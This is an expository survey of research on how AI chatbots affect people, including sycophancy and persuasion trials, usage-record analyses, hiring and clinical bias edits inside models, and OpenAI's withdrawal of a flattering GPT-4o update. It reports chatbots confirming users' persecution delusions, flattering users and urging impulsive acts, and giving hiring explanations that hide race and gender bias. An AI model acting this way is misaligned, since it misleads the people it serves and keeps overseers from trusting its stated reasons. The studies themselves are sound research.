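The effect a trial measures also depends on what its control group does. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave its control group a non-AI activity while the other participants chatted with the companion app Replika. It mentions an earlier study whose control group used AI and the internet as usual. Each control group gives a different version of Y(0), the outcome without the system. A person deciding whether to start using a companion app needs the comparison with ordinary life, while comparison with another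 daily activity helps isolate the effect of the conversation itself.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it affirms what users already think, whether or not they are right. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for this reason. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how such affirmation affects people who discuss a personal conflict. The sycophantic chatbot made them less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted it more, rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

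*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer and included a group without AI. For three weeks in the main trial, 1,364 participants used a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the flattering group would be less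 satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the flattering group the difference was only 0.13 points, although people did not spend less time with others or feel significantly less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the narrower gap accounts for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. This estimate is less certain than the fall itself, because the researchers could randomly assign chatbots but not how understood people felt.

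The study compared two chatbots, so these are effects of flattery and don't show whether a neutral chatbot is better for someone than no chatbot. The researchers had registered social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating.

The team also suspected that a flattering chatbot might turn people against those they were in conflict with, and tested this on 1,099 participants. After a single conversation, flattery had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which flattery made people less willing to put things right. Both results can be true if flattery makes people feel that the matter is closed. In another of the team's experiments, people who had talked to a flattering chatbot felt more strongly that they had already discussed their situation enough.

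### Persuasion that mostly faded

The trials so far measured side effects of ordinary conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared human persuaders with language models that were told to change people's minds. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations without being told whether their partner was human. Only 3.5% to 5.0% of those who were paired with a partner did not give a final answer.

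In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. Elite competitive debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

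The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' speed and length, the models were no longer more persuasive than the debaters, who had since had extra coaching. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims the models made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of such claims correlated closely with persuasiveness, and whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants could barely tell when a larger share of their partner's claims was false.

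The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. They talked with an AI model, a professional canvasser or, in the control group, an AI that discussed something else. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the model by 21.3 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on these figures, but the canvassers' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is much less certain than the 14.7 pence difference.

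In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people, about two-thirds of the original participants, answered the same questions, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, people given a new £1 bonus donated about the same amount whichever partner they had talked to. Someone who read only the first results would greatly overestimate how much one conversation changes a person, although a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election might not need a longer effect.

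### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Unlike trials, which put people in situations that researchers design, usage records capture what people bring to a chatbot unprompted. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

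To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to analyze the conversations. A small model first removed those irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe. The same model wrote short descriptions of the conversations, and software grouped them by similarity so the researchers could read summaries of common patterns without seeing anyone's chat.

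They compared the model's ratings with people's and found that more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of moderate counts as agreeing with either mild or severe. Two raters picking levels at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. The check is some evidence that the model separated harmless conversations from severe ones, but weaker evidence that it separated moderate from severe as a person would.

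Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Another risk is that people hand over their own decisions and actions. In some conversations, for example, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to send, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. The rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software, which made up about 40% of the total.

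The word "potential" is needed because a transcript records only what the user and the chatbot wrote, and it usually ends before any consequences. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the harm had become real, such as a user who came back to say she regretted sending a message that "wasn't me". They found such signs for false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for regretted or misguided actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to go back and tell it.

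The records could also overstate the effects, because people exaggerate and role-play. A user who writes that she confronted her neighbour may not have done so. More importantly, the record doesn't show what would have happened without Claude. She might have found the same encouragement on an online forum, or a friend might have talked her out of the confrontation. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow one person from week to week.

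### Rare events among a billion users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed heavily attached to the chatbot. These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because they are shares of users, while Anthropic's are shares of conversations. If 1,000 people have ten conversations each and one of the 10,000 conversations is alarming, then 0.1% of users are affected but only 0.01% of conversations.

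Small percentages conceal large numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If something happens to 0.01% of them, it happens to

1,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 120,000

people every week. At the 2025 rates, 840,000 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That calculation assumes that the rates stayed the same for a year in which both the models and the users changed, so it gives an order of magnitude at best.

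The rates are hard to measure. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease and a test gives the wrong result for 1% of people. Among a million people, the test will find 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it will also flag 9,999 who are healthy. Anyone who counted the positive results would put the rate at about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. Experts don't always agree in their judgments, either. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were acceptable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

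Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because some people in any large population would have psychotic symptoms or think about suicide without a chatbot. A few of those counted may have got help because ChatGPT gave them the number of a crisis line. OpenAI's figures include no comparison group, so they can't be used to estimate ChatGPT's effect.

Trials have a comparison group but are too small to detect rare harms. Something that happens to one user in 10,000 would most likely happen to none of the 1,364 people in the three-week flattery trial, where the expected number is 0.14. A trial would need about a million participants to include 100 such people. The average effects in trials are therefore consistent with the alarming cases in usage records, because a chatbot could make almost no difference to the average user and still seriously harm 120,000 people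 a week.

### More code, slightly more software

Some effects are visible only across an industry. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 software developers on the website GitHub with records of their use of AI tools. It used a matched event study, which tracks people before and after they adopt a tool and compares them with similar people who have not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

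The increase shrank at each later stage. The same developers started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Since their activity rose 180%, each release now took about 2.2 times as many code changes (2.8/1.3). In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in overall app use. App use is a closer measure than coding activity of the effect on people waiting for better software.

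Their explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A textbook formula shows what this implies. Let A stand for the work that AI speeds up and H for the work that only people do, both starting at 1. If they matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 makes output

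(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

With H fixed at 1, raising A to 2.8 raises output to 1.24, and raising A without limit raises it only to 1.26. These weights are invented, but the result is close to the 30% that Demirer and colleagues observed. It suggests that even faster coding tools would add little unless they also did some of the human work.

Adoption of the tools was not random. A developer may start using an agent just when she begins a large project, and matching her with someone who had a similar past would not correct for that. This timing would inflate the 180% figure, and perhaps the 30% figure too, but it less easily explains the steep drop between them.

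### Young workers and remote work

Usage records can't show whether such tools reduce employment, because they don't include the people who aren't hired. According to Bengio and colleagues, early evidence showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. In *No Widespread Displacement*, published in August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also found no widespread job losses, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

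Remote work could instead explain the gap. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely done at a computer, so they can also be done from home. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people with experience. In that case, the gap would have appeared even without ChatGPT.

In principle, researchers could tell the two explanations apart. If AI is responsible, young people should also be losing ground in AI-exposed jobs done on site, and not in remote jobs that AI can't do. But few jobs fit either description, so researchers have little to compare. Until they can separate the two causes, the 19% gap can't be taken as the size of AI's effect.

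### When good advice lowers what everyone knows

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a harm that none of these studies would detect. In its mathematical model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. Each makes the other more valuable. People who make an effort to learn about their own circumstances also add a little to what everyone knows. When AI advice about those circumstances replaces this effort, people stop adding to the shared knowledge.

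Suppose a hundred farmers share a stock of general knowledge about crops and pests, which starts at 100. Each farmer's harvest is that stock multiplied by how well she understands her own field. She runs small experiments that raise her understanding to 0.6, so she harvests 60. Every year, changes in pests and weather make a tenth of the shared knowledge out of date, and the farmers' experiments together replace it.

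Now an AI adviser tells each farmer about her field with an accuracy of 0.8, and all of them stop experimenting. In the first year they harvest 80. But nobody replaces the tenth of their knowledge that goes out of date each year, so the harvest falls to 72, then 64.8, and in the fourth year 58.3, which is less than they had without the adviser (leaving aside the work they save). No farmer can fix this alone, because by experimenting again she would restore only a hundredth of the yearly loss, or 0.1 units of knowledge, which would add 0.08 to her own harvest.

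A randomised trial in the fourth year would strongly favour the adviser. By then the shared stock has fallen to 72.9, so farmers with the adviser would harvest 58.3 and farmers without it 0.6 × 72.9 = 43.7, an estimated gain of 14.6. This estimate would be correct for any one farmer but misleading about the village, because both groups live with the loss that the adviser caused. The "no interference" condition fails, as it did for microfinance in India.

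In the full model, people respond gradually, and collapse occurs only if they readily cut their effort and the AI is accurate enough. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people may be best off with moderately accurate advice, good enough to help but not so good that they stop learning. They also find that better ways of pooling what people discover always help.

This is a theory, and it rests on some strong assumptions. One is that the adviser in the village never adds anything to the shared stock of knowledge. An AI that ran the experiments itself, or published what it learned from a hundred fields, could make that stock grow. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are at least an attempt to do this. But Tristan Buckmaster worries that mathematicians will now talk less openly, which is the kind of loss the model describes. Nobody has measured whether the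 gain or the loss is larger.

### Where the studies agree and where they clash

The clearest finding shared by trials and usage records is that people like to be affirmed. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said they chose it because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not for the quality of its advice. In Anthropic's records, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The trial relied on paid volunteers and the records on users who chose to give ratings, so the methods have different weaknesses and their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

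A developer that trains its models on users' approval would reward some conversations that those users later regret.

Trials have produced mixed results on whether chatbots draw people away from each other. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the people who talked to ChatGPT longest socialised least at the end. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in time spent with others between the flattering and neutral groups. The second result deserves more weight because people were randomly assigned a chatbot, while those in the first trial chose how much to talk. But three weeks of conversation every other day is fairly light use. Neither trial assigned anyone to talk for an hour a day for a year, which may be closer to how the people in the most worrying transcripts use chatbots.

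Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had sent feedback on. The rise was sharpest after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They do not attribute the rise to the new models, since the mix of people who send feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters.

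None of this research explains why a model behaved as it did. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot flattered people because they had instructed it to. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade by providing information, and limited how fast and how much the models wrote, but didn't alter the computation that chose the claims. Claude wrote "CONFIRMED" to a frightened user without being told to. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies so that developers can train a chatbot on the scores. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the reply with more disempowerment potential higher. Training on such scores may teach a chatbot to write these replies, but the finding doesn't identify what inside Claude produced the word, or whether removing it would have changed what the user did next.

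## Studies that link a mechanism inside a model to an effect on people

To show that a mechanism inside a model affects people, researchers have to change the mechanism, check that the output changes, and then find out what happens to the people who receive it. Very few studies do all three. Most change something inside a model and measure only the effect on its output.

Orgad and colleagues think an internal method should also work better than ordinary remedies such as prompting and fine-tuning, without damaging the model's other abilities. They count an insight as leading to action only if someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. An effect is defined by the same comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

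### Interviews for identical résumés

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models as résumé screeners. They took 111 real IT résumés, changed only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. The instructions seemed to work in this simple setting, where interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models.

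The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B grew to almost 12 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and they persisted when the researchers deleted the careers page's language about diversity.

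This may be partly because the added details made the models stricter. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the bare setting and 40% in the realistic one. A preference can have little effect on who gets an interview when nearly everyone gets one.

The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. It accepted "Tamika Williams" on the stated grounds that her skills from government and military work would transfer to a private company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, and one of its stated reasons was that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

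### Moving race and gender to a midpoint

To remove the gap, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activity. They ran each model on a separate set of invented decisions, averaged its activity for White and for Black candidates, and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gave a direction u of length 1. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they replaced its activity v with

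v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. They did the same for gender, at every layer and for every word or piece of a word.

Suppose activity along the race direction averages 5 for White candidates and 1 for Black candidates, so b, the midpoint, is 3. Résumés at 4.6 and 0.8 would both move to 3. Later layers could then no longer use this direction to distinguish the two candidates, while activity at right angles to it would stay the same. Setting the position to zero would also remove the difference, but doing so left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

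The interview rates in the table are averages over the four anti-discrimination instructions, which stayed in the prompt after the edit. The last column gives the percentage-point change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model, with Meta's details | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | −0.1 |
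| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | −0.5 |

The edit nearly closed the racial gap in every model. Mistral's gender gap shrank less, from 6.8 points to 2.4.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models selected. Mistral's gap closed because its selection rate for Black candidates fell, while the rate for White candidates did not rise. Gemma-3 12B selected more candidates from every group. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but that can't be the whole explanation here, because the new rate of 67% is well above even the favoured group's earlier rate. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to set a new cut-off.

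Prompting worked less well than the edit in this study. Mistral's racial gap ranged from 4 to 15 points, depending on the instruction. Removing names from résumés would not have been enough either. When the researchers added membership of an alumni network at a historically Black or a mostly White university to anonymous résumés, Mistral still favoured the Black universities by 7.6 points. The edit changed this to a 1-point gap in favour of the mostly White ones, even though its race direction came from data that didn't use universities to signal race.

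None of these decisions affected a real applicant. The study measures a model's recommendations, and their effect on applicants would depend on the people who read them. Suppose a model passes 46 of 100 Black candidates and 34 of 100 White candidates to recruiters, who then invite 40% of the Black candidates and half of the White ones. About 18 Black and 17 White candidates get interviews. If an edited model passes 33 from each group to the same recruiters, about 13 Black and 17 White candidates get interviews, so the outcome is less equal even though the model is fairer. Without data on real recruiters, nobody can say whether the edit would make the final result more or less equal.

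### Changing a patient's gender

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct to invent patients with particular diseases. It made 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients female, compared with about 76% in American studies of real patients.

The researchers looked for the source of this with activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts, copied its activity at one point in the first run into the second, and checked whether the output changed. The first prompt was "The patient is Male" and the second asked for a patient with multiple sclerosis. They repeated this for different layers and words, and scored each place by

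(p* − p) / (1 − p),

where p is the probability of "Male" before the patch and p* the probability after it. If a patch raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.90, for instance, it scores 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89.

Information about gender was concentrated in layer 18, at the end of the disease's name. Copying the activity there had little effect at its normal strength, but at twice the strength it made every patient male. Information about race was more spread out, across layer 4 and layers 18 to 20. Copying the activity in several neighbouring layers together worked better than copying it in one, but still less reliably than for gender.

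The gender patch also worked well on other subjects. Copying activity from the word "prostate" changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. But the patch only controls which gender the model writes and doesn't make the proportions realistic. A model that makes all its multiple sclerosis patients male is further from reality than one that makes 94% of them female. Anyone who wants realistic proportions can draw each patient's sex at random and state it in the prompt.

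Ahsan and colleagues also used patching to look for bias in tasks closer to medical practice. They took hospital notes on 1,000 women with anxiety, made the wording gender-neutral, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model predicted risk 3.5 percentage points more often when they patched in "Female" than when they patched in "Male". Writing the patient's gender in the prompt instead gave a difference of 3.6 points. For Black compared with White patients, patching gave a difference of 8.25 points and writing the race in the prompt gave 4.3, but the patching result varied so much between prompts that the two methods may not really differ. Writing gender or race in the prompt therefore detected much of the bias that patching did. On two teaching cases, patching also slightly changed how high the model ranked the correct diagnosis.

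### Removing race from clinical answers

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders on two small versions of Gemma 2 and found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients, and also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. When they amplified it, the share of patients the smaller model classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points, and the share in the larger model rose by 80. Amplifying a feature for White patients had little effect. As in the hiring study, none of the models' explanations mentioned race. Ahsan and Wallace also tested a correction.

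Removing the feature worked well when the models only generated fictional patients. Black patients made up 88% of the cocaine cases that the smaller model generated. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%.

On harder tasks, unlike easier ones, telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better than removing race-related features. The models read real hospital notes or realistic cases and judged a patient's risk of a condition or need for pain relief, and the researchers changed only the stated race. Removing seven to nine race-related features made no difference in three of five tests. In the other two, it closed about a tenth and about a sixth of the gap between Black and White patients. The instruction reduced the gap in four of the five tests, though for cocaine abuse it made the model more likely to suspect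 White patients than Black patients.

It isn't clear why an internal edit succeeded in hiring and mostly failed here. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be entangled with clinical concepts in realistic notes. The methods also differed. Karvonen and Marks used a difference of averages and edited every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace removed autoencoder features from one layer, or from five in a further test. The choice of method may matter as much as the subject, since autoencoder features also did worse than a difference of averages at detecting concepts in the *AxBench* benchmark. Neither team tried the other's correction on its own task.

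Some biases would survive both methods. The American hospital software would still have ranked patients by cost if race had been removed from its internals. The remedy was a different label, which could be found without looking inside the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o is the reverse case, because a great many people saw the output but little is known about the mechanism. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time.

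OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says that the update's results on test questions looked good and that the small number of users who compared it with the existing version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. The model then validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

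OpenAI blames a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. An invented example shows how easily this can happen. A user wants to quit her job on impulse. A candid reply scores 7 on the main reward and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, at 6.4 to 5.8. If they count for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 6.2 to 6.1, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

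This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment. The obvious test is to train the same model without the new reward and see whether the flattery disappears, but neither account reports such a test or describes what changed inside the model. OpenAI's first repair was to change the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. OpenAI meant this to reduce much of the harm quickly but doesn't report how well it worked.

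Neither account measures what happened to users. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, cites press reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and its writer would "love to know how often this actually happens". Such reports also appeared before the update, so they can't show how many cases it caused. OpenAI could compare users who had received the new version with users who kept the old one, but it recorded ratings, preferences and usage, which could all improve if people enjoyed being flattered.

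### Directions for flattery and other traits

Researchers have since tried to measure flattery and other traits inside models. *Persona vectors*, introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, empathy or toxicity. To make one, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, wrote pairs of instructions that asked a small Llama model to show a trait or its opposite, and collected its answers to 40 questions. They took the difference between the model's average activity in the two cases and used it to score new activity for the trait.

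Adding the direction to a model's activity can also make the model more or less sycophantic, but *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports that such steering works unevenly across prompts and can overshoot. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which tested directions for 53 traits, cites a proof that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that different vectors can have the same effect on outputs. A vector that produces flattery therefore may not be the one that causes a model's ordinary flattery.

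Karny and colleagues showed their scores to people designing emotional-support chatbots. The participants' guesses differed from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. People who saw the scores trusted their chatbots more than a control group did, but they didn't revise their designs any differently.

The guesses count as mistakes only if the scores accurately describe how the chatbots behave. If the scores are inaccurate, the extra trust is misplaced. Showing designers a few sample replies would be a simpler aid, but the control group had nothing like that.

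### Four weeks with a steered chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed a model's internal activity and then followed the people who used it. They trained a vector that makes Llama-3.1-70B seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings and talking about itself. They multiplied the vector by five values of λ between −1 and 1 to make five chatbots, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. In a check with 297 people, the chatbots seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and no less coherent.

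In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly chosen version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Participants never found the warm versions significantly more helpful.

Over the month, people with warm versions were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this gap widened even as they enjoyed the chatbot less. Moderately warm versions, rather than the warmest, produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks.

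The warm chatbot's fading appeal helps explain OpenAI's mistake. The chatbot would have won a short comparison by a wide margin, and only a longer comparison could show how much of that margin came from novelty.

Kirk and colleagues chose steering because it allows small, even steps and because users can't easily talk a model out of it, as they can with a prompt. This makes steering useful for measuring doses, but a trial doesn't require it. Ibrahim and colleagues found effects on users with chatbots they had only instructed to flatter.

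The trial also doesn't show whether commercial products use the same mechanism. Kirk and colleagues had another model score the replies of 100 commercial and open models, and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at λ = 0.28. They compared only outputs, so a company's model might be just as warm for different internal reasons, in which case this vector wouldn't help the company change it.

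### Which links the studies measured

The table separates the links that each study measured from those it left to assumption.

| Study | Inside the model | Output | People's response | Later effect on their lives | Plain alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Changed | Measured | Assumed | Assumed | Prompts did worse |
| Ahsan and colleagues | Changed | Measured | Assumed | Assumed | Stating gender in the prompt gave a similar result |
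| Ahsan and Wallace | Changed | Measured | Assumed | Assumed | A prompt did worse on invented patients, better on clinical tasks |
| OpenAI | Not reported | Tested, but not for flattery | Ratings and usage | Not measured | New instructions, then withdrawal |
| Karny and colleagues | Measured | Predicted from internal activity | Measured | Not measured | None tested |
| Kirk and colleagues | Changed | Measured | Measured | Self-reported health over four weeks | Prompting judged less reliable |

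These studies most often omit the last link, from an output or a decision to a person's later life. Only Kirk and colleagues measured it, for one month and with paid volunteers. One reason may be the way the field describes its task. Barez and colleagues define the "interpretability gap" as the distance between what models do and what we understand about how they do it, so a study can help close that gap without involving anyone who uses the model.

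Another reason is that a university team can edit an open model but rarely has access to an employer's hiring records or to hospital patients it could follow. OpenAI had access to both GPT-4o's internal activity and millions of its users, but its published accounts don't report measuring either the mechanism or the harm.

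## The research that would connect explanations to effects

Interpretability researchers and the people who run trials rarely work on the same model at the same time. Several groups have recently proposed changes to how both work. Hardly any of the proposals would require researchers to connect an explanation of a model's output to what later happens in a person's life, but together they contain much of what such a study would need.

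### Judging an explanation by what people do with it

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by its actionability, the degree to which an insight about a model leads to a decision that improves something outside interpretability research. They rate work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely researchers describe the action they recommend. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" rates low, while a procedure detailed enough to follow rates high. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action helps, so a detailed but untested proposal rates low on it. The chess study rates high on both because its researchers turned AlphaZero's concepts into lessons and tested them on grandmasters.

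They blame the shortage of such work partly on incentives. Conferences accept papers just for presenting a new method, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Many researchers also test their methods only on small models and simple tasks, and don't say what anyone should do with the results. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as insufficiently actionable. When a method works, using it takes knowledge of model internals and specialised software, so outsiders usually choose something simpler.

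Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They would credit a new method only with what it adds to an ordinary remedy. If a prompt narrows a gap in interview rates from 12 points to 4 and an internal edit narrows it to 1, the edit counts as a 3-point improvement, not an 11-point one.

A study can meet this standard without involving anyone outside the laboratory. Orgad and colleagues cite as a success a robotics project that identified harmful training examples and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. That result is useful to the robot's developers, but it isn't evidence of how the robot will affect the people it works beside. The paper's table of audiences for interpretability lists developers, engineers, domain experts, end users, policymakers and auditors. It omits people such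 as the refused loan applicant, who never uses the system, although the paper mentions a related field that studies how such people can get a different decision.

### Definitions before methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explainability researchers have been inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for and how to tell whether it worked. They criticize methods that are supposed to help people, and exempt research that aims only to understand model internals.

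The researchers had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve, and only 11% included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The 77% figure is probably about right, but with roughly one answer in eight wrong, the true values for the two 11% figures could be much lower or higher.

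They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. Yet 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. People who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Still, the results suggest that asking users whether an explanation helped is unreliable, because many of them have no way to tell.

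An explanation can be faithful without being useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist had already found but doesn't help her decide what to do about it. They propose that researchers use an automatic score, such as a measure of an explanation's stability, only after showing that it predicts how well people do a particular task. Many existing scores have not been shown to do this.

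One objection to putting definitions first is that deep learning also began with methods that worked and still lacks a theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, visibly better predictions, and that explainability has none. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that definitions must come first. Forecasts about what will happen to people could also provide a signal, since they can turn out wrong whether or not researchers agree on what an explanation is.

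### Trials with a gradual release

In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries, including scientists, AI developers and officials, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They described the study of AI's effects on society as greatly under-emphasised. For mental health, they called for real-world trials with a cautious, gradual release, as with a new medicine. Researchers would begin with small controlled tests and expand them in stages, looking for unexpected side effects.

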